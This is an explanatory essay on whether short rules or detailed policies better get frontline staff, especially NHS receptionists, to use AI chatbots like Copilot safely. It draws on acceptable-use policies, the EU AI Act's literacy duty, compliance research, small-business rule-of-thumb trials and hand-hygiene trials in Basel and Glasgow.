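# Short rules or detailed policies: how to get frontline staff to use AI tools safely

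## Short rules, detailed policies and AI at the front line

Employers who let staff use AI tools, such as chatbots that draft and summarise text, usually issue rules for them. Some give staff a sentence or two to remember, while others publish a policy several pages long. The choice matters a good deal for frontline staff, who deal directly with patients, customers, pupils or the public, or with their records, and who are not specialists in AI or security. They handle other people's confidential information all day, often while people are waiting.

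Suppose a patient at a hospital clinic in England would like a shorter version of a consultant's two-page letter about them. The receptionist wants to use a chatbot to shorten it, and the one available is Microsoft's Copilot.

University Hospitals of Liverpool Group's staff notice, *Copilot Chat launches*, bans staff from entering patient or confidential information into Copilot Chat, including in uploaded files. Anyone who does so has committed a data breach, which should be recorded in the incident log. A receptionist who wants the chatbot to shorten a letter containing patient information can tell within seconds that this isn't allowed, and shortens it by hand instead.

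The national policy allows the receptionist to use Copilot to shorten the letter, with conditions. Many health organisations in England share an email and office-software service, NHS.net Connect, and under its *M365 Copilot and M365 Copilot Chat (Web) Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) staff may use Copilot for clinical administration, including with sensitive information. They must work on a managed device signed in to their NHS.net Connect account, verify the output, label it as Copilot's and attach a disclaimer that a person needs to review it. They must not use Copilot for anything that requires clinical judgement. But shortening a letter means choosing what to leave out, and deciding whether to cut the line about a drug dose is arguably a clinical judgement. The policy doesn't address this. Under the national policy, local policies always take precedence, so a Liverpool receptionist who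 had studied it would still have to obey the short rule.

Other trusts set different limits. The *Generative Artificial Intelligence (Gen AI) User Guide* (2026) from East London NHS Foundation Trust (ELFT) permits Copilot Chat for summarising non-clinical notes but forbids it for clinical information such as consultation notes. Patient Safety Learning's *Copilot has arrived in the NHS* describes a patient safety manager whose trust banned entering any patient or staff data into Copilot and said it would hold staff accountable for breaking the ban. This contradicted other advice the manager had received, and the manager felt exposed. A short rule is easy to follow, but it can forbid useful work that other authorities consider safe, and staff who receive conflicting guidance bear the risk.

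### What staff remember and what they look up

A short rule, also called a heuristic or rule of thumb, is an instruction brief enough to recall and apply without looking anything up. A detailed policy is a written document that sets out definitions, permitted and forbidden uses, exceptions and procedures. An acceptable-use policy is a detailed policy on how staff may use an organisation's computers, data or AI tools. A checklist is a short list of steps that a person ticks off during a task. It can be as brief as a short rule, but people don't need to remember it as long as it is within reach when the task begins.

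An employer can use all of these together. The University of Southern California's *Generative AI General Policy* (2026) does something like this. It opens with a small grid that lists four classes of data down the side and two groups of tools across the top, the university's own enterprise tools and all others. An employee who remembers the grid knows most of what they need on an ordinary day, and can look up the definitions and the procedure for exceptions when an unusual case comes up.

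The combination works only if the brief version and the full version agree, and here they do not. The grid allows confidential data, such as student education records, in the enterprise tools only with advance written approval. The body of the policy allows staff to use confidential data with those tools if they take care, and requires written approval only for a stricter class, restricted confidential data. An employee following the grid and a colleague following the full text would therefore treat the same student record differently.

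Many employers never write a detailed policy. In *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025), managers at 11 software companies described their rules for chatbots. Three companies had a formal policy document. Most passed the rules on by word of mouth, by email or in a company-wide announcement, often as a single line about not sharing confidential information. Managers in the smaller companies thought this worked well, though they were judging their own arrangements, and their staff were software engineers. Two companies had noticed that developers were likely to overlook a policy stored on an intranet or shared drive, so they put the text into the chatbot's own interface, where staff had to read it before they could start.

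Deciding which instructions staff should remember and which they can safely look up matters more than choosing between a short rule and a long policy. Nobody needs to memorise ELFT's procedure for approving a new AI tool, which has four steps and involves an executive-level board. But staff should remember which chatbot may receive a patient's name, because a receptionist will make that decision just before pasting it in.

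### Four kinds of mistake

Rules for AI tools try to prevent four kinds of mistake, which arise at different moments in the work.

Staff can put confidential data into the wrong tool. ELFT warns that a public chatbot may learn from what people type into it and reproduce the information for other users. NHS England's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* says that the enterprise version of Copilot does not train on an organisation's data. Pasting the same text can therefore be a breach in a public chatbot but routine in enterprise Copilot. This is largely why shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the employer's approval, is a worry.

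Staff can also pass on false output. Chatbots sometimes produce fluent statements with no basis in fact, called hallucinations. NHS England holds staff responsible for checking accuracy, where possible against an independent second source. A receptionist who followed every rule about data could still use a chatbot to shorten a letter and send it out with the wrong clinic date.

A third mistake is to hide the use of AI from people entitled to know about it. ELFT wants staff to identify AI-generated content clearly when they write to service users, because hiding it may cause mistrust if someone reasonably expected a human reply. Under the national policy, it is good practice to tell meeting participants that Copilot is transcribing and to let them opt out.

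The last concerns AI agents, programs that carry out steps on their own, such as fetching files or answering queries. The mistake here is to give an agent access or authority it should not have. NHS England says agents should not have access to patient record systems or triage systems, and NHS.net Connect has a separate *Copilot Extensibility Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) for agents, which users can build themselves. Even without an agent, M365 Copilot can draw on nearly everything its user has permission to open, so a one-sentence prompt can bring up files from a folder that somebody shared too widely years ago. This mistake is hard to catch with a rule of thumb because staff make it once, while setting something up, and the harm may follow weeks later, when nobody is at the keyboard.

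Even if staff obey a ban on patient data, an AI-written letter about parking can still contain an invented fact. This is presumably why the Liverpool notice also includes a request for colleagues to read over the final content before they use or share it.

### Why employers write the long document anyway

Even if every receptionist remembered the short rule perfectly, the employer would want a detailed policy, because regulators, auditors, lawyers and suppliers need it too.

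The UK data protection regulator (the ICO) reprimanded Staines Health Group, a general practice, in a case that did not involve AI but shows how a regulator views written processes and training. According to the ICO's *GP surgery reprimanded after excessive medical history of terminally ill patient sent* (2026), an insurer asked the practice to send five years of a dying patient's records to the patient for review. The practice instead sent 23 years of records straight to the insurer, and the patient believed that this reduced the payout. The ICO listed the lack of any written process for insurance requests and the lack of regular refresher training among the failures behind the incident. The employee had taken a course on insurance requests in April 2022 and one on information governance in March 2024, according to the law firm Nelsons' *A Costly Oversight*. The practice also reported the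 breach late because it could not open password-protected information while a colleague was on leave and had no contingency plan, as Pulse's *GPs urged to review data protection processes as practice given reprimand* explains. The regulator treated the lack of a written process as a failing in its own right, though one case cannot establish that such a process would have prevented the disclosure. The practice then wrote one and added a sign-off sheet.

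American health organisations must by law keep their privacy policies in writing and retain the documentation for at least six years, the limitation period for civil penalties, according to the US health department's explanation of its privacy rule, reprinted in Bricker's *HIPAA Regulations*. Federal regulations, published online in the government's eCFR, also require them to have and apply sanctions against staff who break those policies.

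Rules also need to be precise if staff can be disciplined for breaking them. At USC, a violation of the AI policy may count as serious misconduct, for which the heaviest penalty is dismissal. In *Registrar nearly loses trainee position over use of AI*, Baird describes a trainee general practitioner who faced termination weeks before final examinations after using ChatGPT to produce medical documentation. To punish someone fairly, an employer has to show what the rule forbade, whom it bound and whether an exception applied, and a one-line slogan gives little of that information.

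Auditors also need a written standard to check the records against. NHS England recommends regular reviews of how people use Copilot and its outputs, and USC schedules periodic internal audits.

Contracts account for much of the remaining length. Licences and research sponsors impose conditions that the employer must pass on, and the NHS policy divides data-protection roles among NHS England, local organisations, Accenture and Microsoft. This division matters if something goes wrong, but a receptionist will never need to recall it. The web page that introduces the policy, *M365 Copilot Acceptable Use Policy*, makes reading and upholding the document a condition of access for every user. That condition gives the employer evidence that it told people the rules, but not that they remember them.

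### The European duty on AI literacy

European Union law adds a duty to educate staff. Article 4 of the AI Act applies to providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their work, so it covers any employer whose staff use a chatbot, whatever its size or sector. The article originally required these organisations to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had sufficient AI literacy.

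The duty is now softer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July 2026, replaced the article, and Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force with renewed focus* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on 27 July. Providers and deployers must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The measures must take account of people's knowledge and experience, the context of use and the persons affected. The new text expressly adds that organisations need not guarantee any specific level of literacy in any individual. Legislators made the change because, they said, a stringent duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller enterprises in particular.

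The German regulator's guidance, Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, says this leaves employers with no need for standardised training, certificates or an AI officer. It still advises them to keep good records of what they do, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if harm results. The European Commission's *AI literacy questions and answers*, which covers the older wording, warned that merely asking staff to read an AI system's instructions for use might be ineffective and insufficient. That warning is just as sensible as practical advice after the amendment.

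Article 4 therefore prescribes neither a short rule nor a detailed policy. An employer could plausibly satisfy it with a few rules and some practice in applying them, as long as the measures suit the staff and the employer can document them. An organisation can also meet the legal duty without finding out whether its rules work. Even the earlier, stricter version did not require anyone to test what employees knew, as the Spanish AI agency AESIA pointed out.

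### From knowledge to harm

It is hard to tell whether short rules or detailed policies work better, because studies of workplace rules measure success at four levels. Some test knowledge, such as whether employees can state the rule or pick the right answer in a quiz. Some ask about stated intention, meaning what employees expect to do. Others observe compliance, the share of occasions requiring the rule on which staff followed it. A few count actual harm, such as infections, stolen passwords or disclosed records. Success at one level does not reliably lead to success at the next.

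The receptionist may be able to recite the ban on patient data but not intend to follow it for a letter with the name removed, because applying it there seems absurd. Even a receptionist who sincerely intends to comply can fail to notice that the ban applies, for example to a meeting transcript that mentions one patient in passing. People asked about their intentions also have some reason to give the answer their employer would like.

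The gap between compliance and harm is easier to miss. A rule may have low coverage, meaning that it would address only a small share of the possible harm even if everyone followed it. The required act may also achieve little. For example, a hurried glance at a chatbot's summary can count as "checking the output" in an audit but catch almost no errors. Harm is also hard to measure when it is rare. If one improper paste in 10,000 led to a complaint, a trial that recorded 500 such pastes in each of two groups would very probably record no complaints, and researchers could not tell which group's rule protected patients better.

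Compliance can also rise without staff learning the rule. One company in the study by Khojah and colleagues blocked outside chatbots at its firewall, so its engineers could comply, at least on the company network, without knowing the rule. If an employer introduces a new rule and a new block in the same month, a later fall in incidents is weak evidence that the rule worked.

### Three older fields

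Research on AI rules is new, but employers have long had to choose between short rules and detailed policies in other fields. In infection control, security awareness and data handling, they ask busy people who are not specialists to repeatedly take small precautions, usually for someone else's benefit and often when skipping them would have done no harm. Researchers in these fields have had time to measure behaviour and sometimes harm, as well as quiz scores. The comparisons are useful but limited, because AI use differs from each of these fields.

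In infection control, an observer on a ward can see whether nurses clean their hands as they approach a bed, but nobody across the room can see what a nurse types into a chatbot. Copilot saves prompts and responses in the user's mailbox, so an employer could in principle count breaches there. The employer has no such record when staff use a chatbot on a personal phone.

Security awareness training mostly concerns fraudulent messages, which come from strangers and which employees lose little by ignoring. Employees choose to use AI tools because the tools save time, and they lose some of that time as soon as they obey a rule restricting their use. Advice that works for suspicious emails may therefore not work for a useful assistant.

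Data handling is the closest comparison, and the Staines case could have happened with a chatbot instead of an email. But sending a record to the wrong insurer is a single mistake in sharing information. A chatbot also returns answers, and a rule about what staff may enter doesn't protect against mistakes in those answers.

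## Why a short rule might protect better, and when it should not

A receptionist about to paste a letter into a chatbot has a few seconds to decide, and perhaps a queue at the desk. Only guidance that comes to mind in those seconds can affect the decision. People can hold very little in working memory, which stores what they are dealing with at the moment. Arráiz, Bhanot and Calero (2019), in *Less is More*, tested small-business owners in Ecuador during working hours and found they could repeat a string of about six digits on average. Owners who spent more time on housework and caring tended to manage fewer. If a policy depends on the tool, the data, the purpose and the device, a busy person will either stop to look it up or guess.

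The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one, as well as quicker. His argument applies when nobody knows all the possible outcomes or how likely they are. Building a complex rule means using past cases to estimate how much weight to give each of many factors. If there are few cases, some of those estimates will reflect chance features of the sample and cause errors in new cases. A simple rule misses part of the real pattern, but it relies on fewer estimates that could be wrong. Complex rules tend to be more accurate when data are plentiful and conditions are stable.

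Gigerenzer and colleagues have studied a kind of simple rule called the fast-and-frugal tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions, each of which can end the decision. A standard example comes from the doctors Lee Green and David Mehr, who worked with a Michigan hospital that was sending too many patients with suspected heart trouble to its coronary care unit. In their tree, a patient whose electrocardiogram shows a certain change goes to coronary care. Otherwise, the doctor asks whether chest pain is the main complaint. If it isn't, the patient gets an ordinary bed. If it is, the doctor checks a short list of other warning signs. A patient with any of them goes to coronary care, and a patient with none gets an ordinary bed. The tree required no scoring, but it sorted patients better than the doctors had done unaided, and at least as well as a statistical formula that required a table of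 probabilities and a calculator.

Only part of this applies to AI rules. Green and Mehr could check their tree against what happened to the patients, but few employers have comparable records of chatbot mistakes. Much of an AI policy also isn't a prediction. A contract can settle whether a supplier trains its model on an employer's data, for example, and adding detail about this will not make the policy less accurate. The tree's fixed order of questions is more useful. A receptionist can decide many cases without opening the policy by first asking whether the employer has approved the tool, and stopping if it has not.

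### The compliance budget

Staff who remember a rule may still be unwilling to follow it. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not comply with security policies. The main factors were the drawbacks and benefits of compliance for the employee, and those the employee expected for the organisation. The paper proposes that managers treat willingness to comply as a budget. Each demand uses some of it, and once it is gone, staff start looking for ways round further rules.

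*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on this work, adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than any burden that could be measured, and that the perceived burden builds up from task to task. It includes mental effort, delay and the trouble of restarting interrupted work. In the longer term, it leads some employees to stop answering email from home or do without a company laptop.

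Ignoring a rule can be a reasonable choice for the person concerned. *Costs and benefits of authentication advice* (2020) cites Cormac Herley's argument that rejecting security advice is economically rational for users, since the effort of following it can outweigh the harm it would prevent. In *Comply or die is dead*, a later interview study of 126 employees, the main reason for breaking security policies was a perceived conflict with productive work.

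The budget is still a metaphor. Seventeen interviews can show that employees reason this way, but not how large the budget is or whether obeying one rule really makes people less willing to obey another.

The idea also supports short rules less than it appears to. A short rule saves staff the effort of finding out what to do, but they still have to do it. Under the Liverpool ban, the receptionist might spend ten minutes on every letter. A colleague under the longer national policy might need an hour to learn the conditions and then save several minutes on each letter. After a month, the short ban could easily have used up more goodwill than the long policy.

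### A test with small businesses

*Keeping It Simple* (Drexler, Fischer and Schoar, 2014) directly compares simple and fuller instruction in bookkeeping. The economists worked with ADOPEM, a bank in the Dominican Republic that lends mainly to people on low incomes. Most of the clients in the trial were women, and typical businesses were small shops, food sellers and beauty salons. The researchers randomly assigned 402 clients to a standard accounting course, 404 to a course in rules of thumb and 387 to no course.

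Both courses met once a week for three hours, the accounting course for six weeks and the rule-of-thumb course for five. The first three classes were the same. After that, the accounting group learned to record income and expenses and calculate profit from those records. The rule-of-thumb group learned, among other things, to keep business and household money in two separate drawers and to leave an IOU whenever they moved money from one to the other. At the end of the month, the owner could count the money in the business drawer to see what the business had earned.

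Owners reported their practices in a survey at least a year after the courses. The table shows changes in percentage points compared with owners who had no course. The last column gives the probability of seeing a gap at least this large between the courses if they worked equally well.

| Practice | No course | Accounting course | Rules of thumb | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps business and personal cash apart | 71% | 0 | +8 | 0.014 |
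| Keeps accounting records | 58% | +4 | +11 | 0.095 |
| Keeps separate business and personal accounts | 50% | +3 | +12 | 0.103 |
| Sets aside cash for business expenses | 48% | +7 | +12 | 0.188 |
| Calculates revenue formally | 72% | +2 | +6 | 0.242 |

All five gains from the rules of thumb are statistically significant compared with no course, while only one of the gains from accounting is. The evidence that the simple course worked better than the standard one is weaker. When the two are compared directly, the difference is clear only for keeping cash apart. On an index that combines all the business practices, the difference could well be due to chance (p = 0.195).

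Owners may also have told the surveyors what the course had taught them to say. Drexler and colleagues therefore counted contradictions in the answers, such as higher sales in a bad week than in a good one. Half of the owners who took no course made at least one such error. The share was 9 percentage points lower in the rule-of-thumb group and 4 points lower in the accounting group, though the difference between the two courses could again be due to chance. The rule-of-thumb group also reported higher sales in bad weeks, but this result disappears if the analysis does not adjust for sales before the course.

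The rules of thumb helped most among owners who had neither finished high school nor received any financial training. Those offered rules of thumb were 12 percentage points less likely to contradict themselves than those offered accounting. The accounting course may even have harmed these owners, who reported lower sales in bad weeks than similar owners with no course. They may have spent time on techniques they never mastered, or become more realistic about their sales. Among better-educated owners, the two courses gave similar results.

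This finding may not apply to a one-line notice. The rule-of-thumb course was simple, but it took 15 hours to teach. The owners were also looking after their own money, whereas a receptionist who follows a data rule mostly protects someone else.

Arráiz and colleagues ran a similar comparison with 2,408 owners in Ecuador. Owners offered a four-hour session on rules of thumb had 7.3% higher sales and 8.2% higher profits than those offered nothing, though both results are statistically significant only by a loose standard. A traditional course had no detectable effect. Here too, the differences in sales and profits between the two training groups could be due to chance. The courses also differed in much more than simplicity. Bank officers taught the traditional course during visits of 15 to 30 minutes, while the rule-of-thumb group had a classroom session, free taxis, cash boxes and a 30-day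 challenge with a prize draw.

The Ecuador trial offers some support for the argument from memory. The rules of thumb produced significant gains among owners who recalled fewer digits than average, but not among the rest. For sales and profits, however, the researchers could not rule out that the effects were equal in the two groups.

*Heuristics on Call* (Cole, Joshi and Schoar, 2024) tested a cheaper version, business training by mobile phone, in India and the Philippines. The results were weaker. Practices improved slightly, and the study found no evidence of an effect on sales or profits, although its estimates were too imprecise to rule out a meaningful one. Across the three trials, simple instruction changed habits more reliably than business results.

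### Wrong at the edges

A short rule is crude, so it forbids some harmless acts and permits some harmful ones. Lawyers call these faults overinclusiveness and underinclusiveness, and the Liverpool ban has both. A longer rule can separate harmful acts from harmless ones more accurately, with an exception for each kind of case that the short rule gets wrong.

Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separates the question of when a legal command gets its content from the question of how complex it is. In Kaplow's terms, a rule gets its content before people act, like a speed limit of 50. A standard gets it afterwards, like a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, which a court interprets once there has been an accident. Either can be simple or complex. A speed limit can be one number, or it can vary with the weather, the vehicle and the time of day. A court can judge reasonable speed on one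 factor or on twenty. Legal scholars often treat crudeness as a weakness of rules in general, but in many cases they are comparing a simple rule with a complex standard, and the rule is crude because it is simple.

Kaplow argues that the choice between rules and standards depends largely on how much work each requires. A rule takes more work to write, because someone has to decide its content in advance. A standard takes less, but everyone subject to it then has to work out what it requires, as does whoever judges them later. The more often a situation arises, the more worthwhile it is to do that work once. People are also more likely to follow a requirement if they can easily find out beforehand what it is. A hospital whose staff handle patient letters all day should therefore decide in advance which chatbot may receive them. If someone wants to use AI to translate a child-protection interview,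 which might happen once a year, it may be enough to tell staff to ask a named person.

### Short and vague are different properties

*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) describes precision as how finely a command distinguishes between kinds of behaviour. A rule can be short without being vague. "Use AI responsibly" is short and vague, but "Never put patient information into Copilot Chat" is about as easy to remember, and a colleague could usually tell whether someone had broken it. Long documents can be vague too. Ten pages on fairness and accountability may not help the receptionist decide what to do with the letter.

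A vague instruction to use AI "responsibly" works like one of Kaplow's standards. The employer decides what the word meant only after a complaint, and until then the employee carries the risk. Even a precise short rule usually leaves some cases unclear, because people cut definitions first when they shorten a text. The Liverpool receptionist may still wonder whether a letter with the name removed counts as patient information.

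Researchers disagree about whether specific wording helps. It makes clear what people should do, but it may also encourage them to do only what is listed. Boussalis, Feldman and Smith (2017), in *Experimental Analysis of the Effect of Standards on Compliance and Performance*, asked participants to edit a document. The eight versions of the task varied whether the instructions were general or detailed, whether they appealed to good faith, and whether there was monitoring. The researchers measured compliance with the instructions separately from the quality of the editing.

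The researchers expected detailed instructions combined with monitoring to raise compliance but damage performance and trust. They thought detail would work better alongside an appeal to good faith, because the detail would then guide people without weakening their commitment. In the experiment, specific instructions led to better performance than vague ones, at least in a task like editing, where people need guidance. Checking a chatbot's summary is a similar task, so an employer who shortens a rule about it should probably keep the specifics and cut other parts. But the experiment involved a single task, so it can't show how much of a detailed instruction people would remember months later.

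### Too many short rules

A precise short rule covers only a few situations. The obvious remedy is to add more rules, but this can produce a long list. For *152 Simple Steps to Stay Safe Online* (2017), Reeder, Ion and Consolvo asked more than 200 security experts for their three most important pieces of advice for people who are not good with technology. Each expert's answers were generally sensible, but together they included 152 different pieces of advice.

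Redmiles and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web* (2020). They extracted 374 distinct recommendations from online documents and had 1,586 users and 41 security professionals rate them. Most users found most of the advice at least somewhat understandable and feasible. Choosing between the recommendations was difficult because the professionals considered 89% of them effective and placed 118 among the top five things a user should do.

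This advice came from many uncoordinated sources, whereas an employer can decide what its own staff hear. But rules can also accumulate inside an organisation. The data protection officer, the IT department and the clinical safety lead may each have a short rule that they consider essential, and each may be right. Twenty short rules are as hard to remember as a long policy, and they lack its definitions and exceptions. If the compliance budget works as proposed, a new rule, such as one about labelling AI text, could also weaken compliance with existing ones, such as the rule about patient data. Neither study of security advice tested this.

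### The arithmetic of protection

Employers who have to choose between rules can compare them with a simple formula:

**Protection = coverage × compliance × effect when followed**

Coverage is the share of possible harm that a rule addresses. Compliance is the share of opportunities, or occasions when the rule applies, on which staff follow it. The effect when followed is how much of the harm covered by the rule is prevented when staff follow it.

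In this invented example, a short rule covers 60% of the possible harm, and staff follow it 75% of the time. A full policy covers 100%, but staff follow it only 30% of the time. If both are equally effective when followed, we can compare them on coverage and compliance alone. The short rule then addresses 0.60 × 0.75 = 45% of the harm, and the policy addresses 1.00 × 0.30 = 30%.

The detailed policy protects better than the short rule once compliance with the policy passes 45%. In general, the break-even point is the short rule's coverage times its compliance, divided by the policy's coverage. With both compliance rates unchanged, the policy would also protect better if the short rule's coverage fell below 40%.

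Rules often differ in how much harm they prevent when followed, and this can make a detailed policy protect better than a short rule. Suppose staff who obey the short rule "check before you send" glance over the text and catch 40% of the errors, while those who follow the policy compare the text with the original and catch 80%. With the same coverage and compliance as before, the short rule prevents 18% of the harm and the policy 24%. Hospitals face the same question with hand-rubbing, where a routine with fewer steps may be easier to follow but could leave more bacteria on the hands.

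The formula counts all harms equally unless someone weights them. An employer will probably estimate coverage by counting incidents, although one leaked child-protection record can do more damage than a hundred leaked appointment times. If the 40% of incidents that the short rule misses cause 70% of the damage, the rule covers only 30% of the damage. At 75% compliance, it addresses 22.5%, less than the policy does.

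Average compliance can mislead in a similar way. The formula would overstate the protection if staff followed a rule on quiet days but dropped it when the clinic was full, which may be when mistakes are most likely.

A total ban on chatbots could score very well, because the formula also leaves out the hours that staff lose by doing everything by hand and the harm if some of them turn to a chatbot on their own phones.

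Finally, most employers could have both a short rule and a policy, but the formula treats them as alternatives. Their scores of 45% and 30% can't be added, because the two cover much of the same harm. If staff follow the short rule 75% of the time where it applies, and follow the policy 30% of the time in the remaining 40% of cases, the two together would address 45% + 12% = 57% of the harm. This assumes that a long policy doesn't make staff less willing to follow the short rule, which the compliance budget gives some reason to doubt.

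## Trials of shorter hygiene rules in hospitals

Hospital researchers have compared a short and a long instruction for disinfecting hands with alcohol. They counted how often staff followed each version and measured the bacteria left on the skin. These measurements give figures for two terms of the protection formula, compliance and the effect of a rule when followed, which employers writing AI rules usually have to guess.

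### When to clean hands and how to clean them

The World Health Organization (WHO) has one rule about when health workers should clean their hands and another about how. The rule about timing, known as the Five Moments, is to clean them before touching a patient, before a clean or sterile procedure, after a risk of exposure to body fluids, after touching a patient and after touching the patient's surroundings. Nurses can notice each of these moments at the bedside, so they don't have to judge how dirty their hands are.

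The rule about technique is harder to remember. It has six steps, which Syfrah's *NCT04187040* (2019), a copy of the registry record for a planned trial, lists in roughly these terms:

1. Rub palm against palm.
2. Rub palm against palm with the fingers interlaced.
3. Rub the right palm over the back of the left hand with the fingers interlaced, then swap hands.
4. Rub the backs of the fingers against the opposite palm with the fingers interlocked.
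5. Clasp the left thumb in the right palm and rub it with a turning motion, then swap.
6. Rub the clasped fingers of the right hand round in the left palm, then swap.

Graham Ayliffe developed the sequence in 1978 to standardise laboratory tests of hand-cleaning products, according to *Comparing the effectiveness of hand hygiene techniques in reducing the microbial load* (Price, Gozdzielewska and colleagues, 2022). A fixed routine makes sense in a laboratory, where every volunteer has to rub their hands in the same way, but a nurse walking between two beds has to recall it unaided.

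The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has a shorter version, which tells staff to put handrub on one palm and rub it over all surfaces of both hands until they are dry. University Hospital Basel in Switzerland adapted this into three steps: cover all surfaces of the hands in whatever way seems best, rub the fingertips in the opposite palm, and rub both thumbs. The Basel version is just as short but names the thumbs and fingertips, which health workers miss most often, according to *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* (Tartari, Bellissimo-Rodrigues and colleagues, 2024).

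Staff can follow the rule about when to clean their hands and still neglect the one about how. Tartari and colleagues cite an observational study at the Basel hospital in which staff cleaned their hands on 93.2% of the occasions that called for it, but followed the six-step technique only 8.5% of the time. Years of training may not help much. In *Hand Hygiene Accuracy of Students and Staff at a Dutch Dental School*, only 2.8% of 250 participants covered their hands completely, and students near the end of a six-year course did no better than beginners. For chatbot output, a rule like "Check before you send" also specifies when to check but not how.

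### Twelve wards in Basel

In October and November 2015, researchers randomly assigned 12 wards at the Basel hospital to the three-step or the six-step technique. Assigning whole wards (a cluster-randomised trial) reduces the risk that colleagues who work together will copy each other's method. Observers recorded 2,923 occasions when staff should have cleaned their hands. The table gives the results from *Simplifying the World Health Organization Protocol* (2019).

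| Outcome | Three-step wards | Six-step wards |
|---|---|---|
| Staff cleaned their hands when they should have | 75.9% (1,151 of 1,516) | 65.0% (915 of 1,407) |
| Staff who cleaned their hands completed every step | 51.7% (595 of 1,151) | 12.7% (116 of 915) |
| Median reduction in bacteria | about 89% | about 91% |

The researchers measured bacteria on a logarithmic scale, where a reduction of 1 means that a tenth of the bacteria remain. The median reduction was 0.97 with three steps and 1.04 with six, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.629). This doesn't prove that the two techniques are equally effective, but the researchers also concluded that the short one was not worse by a margin that would matter.

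Part of the gap in technique arises because six steps offer twice as many chances to leave one out as three. If staff on the six-step wards had the same independent chance of completing each step, that chance would have to be about 71% for 12.7% of them to complete all six. At 71% per step, about 36% of people would complete a three-step routine. The actual figure was 51.7%, so the short routine did better than its length alone would predict. This is only a rough check, since some steps are harder than others and a careful person tends to be careful throughout. Nearly half of the hand rubs on the three-step wards still lacked a step.

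More surprisingly, staff using the shorter technique also cleaned their hands more often at the required times, even though the technique doesn't change those times. One explanation is the compliance budget, since a shorter rub takes less effort. But staff knew which technique they were using, and a new method may have drawn their attention to hand hygiene. With only 12 wards, a few with unusually diligent staff could also account for part of the gap.

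We can apply the formula to these figures if we count bacteria removed as protection. On the three-step wards, staff cleaned their hands on 75.9% of occasions and removed about 89% of the bacteria when they did, which comes to 68% of the bacteria across all occasions. The same calculation gives 59% for the six-step wards. It assumes that both techniques have the same coverage, that hands carry equal numbers of bacteria on every occasion, that the median is close to the average, and that the sampled hand rubs were typical.

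An incomplete rub still removes bacteria, so this calculation should leave out the rate for completing every step. Multiplying by that rate would give about 35% for the three-step wards and 7% for the others, as if incomplete rubs did nothing. Most people on the six-step wards left something out, yet the typical reduction there was still about nine-tenths. A Danish study of 117 hospital staff by Laustsen and colleagues (2008), included in the review by Price and colleagues, also found a partial benefit. Before a clinical procedure, staff who performed the six steps correctly removed 90% of the bacteria, and those who made mistakes removed 60%.

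### A different answer in Glasgow

Reilly, Price and colleagues (2016) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of 6-Step vs 3-Step Hand Hygiene Technique*. They recruited 42 doctors and 78 nurses from 15 wards of a large Glasgow teaching hospital and randomly assigned 60 to each technique. The three-step group used the CDC's version.

Just after each participant had contact with a patient, a researcher took a bacterial sample from the participant's dominant hand. The participant then looked at a card with a diagram of the assigned technique and rubbed in 3 millilitres of alcohol, and the researcher took a second sample. Afterwards, participants rinsed their hands and repeated the technique with a fluorescent gel, so that ultraviolet light would show any patches they had missed.

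Everyone in the three-step group followed the instructions, but only 39 of the 60 people in the six-step group (65%) completed every step, even with the card in front of them and two researchers present. Bacteria nevertheless fell more in the six-step group, from a median of 1,900 to 380 per millilitre, compared with 1,200 to 750 in the three-step group (Price, Reilly and colleagues, 2015, *Hand hygiene techniques*). Because the groups started from different levels, the researchers also compared each person's counts before and after. Typically 31% of the bacteria remained after six steps and 65% after three (p = 0.02).

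In the six-step group, people who completed every step had a larger reduction than those who missed one. The full routine might work better, or the people who completed it might have been more careful in general. The researchers checked the steps during a separate rub with fluorescent gel, so they couldn't be certain that participants had followed the same steps with the alcohol a few minutes earlier.

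These figures would reverse the result of the formula. In Glasgow, three steps removed 35% of the bacteria and six steps removed 69%. If staff achieved those reductions while cleaning their hands as often as they did in Basel, the short technique would remove 27% of the total and the long one 45%. The short technique is about half as effective each time, so even perfect compliance would remove only 35%, less than the long technique removes at 65% compliance.

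### Why the trials disagree

The most important difference between the Glasgow and Basel versions is probably in the three steps themselves. Glasgow's "Cover all surfaces and rub until dry" is short and rather vague, while Basel's version gives the thumbs and fingertips a step each. It's hard to see how a participant holding the Glasgow card could have failed to comply, so the perfect compliance rate is weak evidence of how well people cleaned their hands. Only 9 of the 59 people in Glasgow's three-step group covered every area that the six steps name, although the missed patches were small, since average coverage was about 99% in both groups.

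The conditions also favoured different techniques. In Glasgow, participants had a card to follow, so they did not have to remember the technique. The hospital already used the six-step technique, so many of them had presumably practised it. People also tend to behave better when they know they are being watched (the observer effect), and two researchers watched the Glasgow participants at close range. Basel had observers too, but they watched routine work, in which few people completed the six steps. The Glasgow trial therefore comes closer to showing what each technique can achieve, while the Basel trial comes closer to showing how staff use it on an ordinary shift.

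Finally, the Glasgow researchers prompted every hand rub, so they could not have found that the short technique led staff to clean their hands more often, which was its main advantage in Basel.

A laboratory trial helps to separate these explanations. *Simplifying the WHO 'how to hand rub' technique* (Tschudin-Sutter, 2017) tested the Basel version in a crossover trial, meaning that the same people tried both techniques. Price and colleagues summarise the details. The 32 medical students had *E. coli* bacteria put on their hands, then rubbed their hands for 30 seconds with each technique, and all of them performed every step. The three steps reduced the bacteria by a median of 4.45 on the logarithmic scale and the six steps by 3.91, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). So when people follow the instructions exactly, the Basel three steps work at least as well as the six. This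 may be because people with fewer movements to fit into 30 seconds can spend longer on their thumbs and fingertips.

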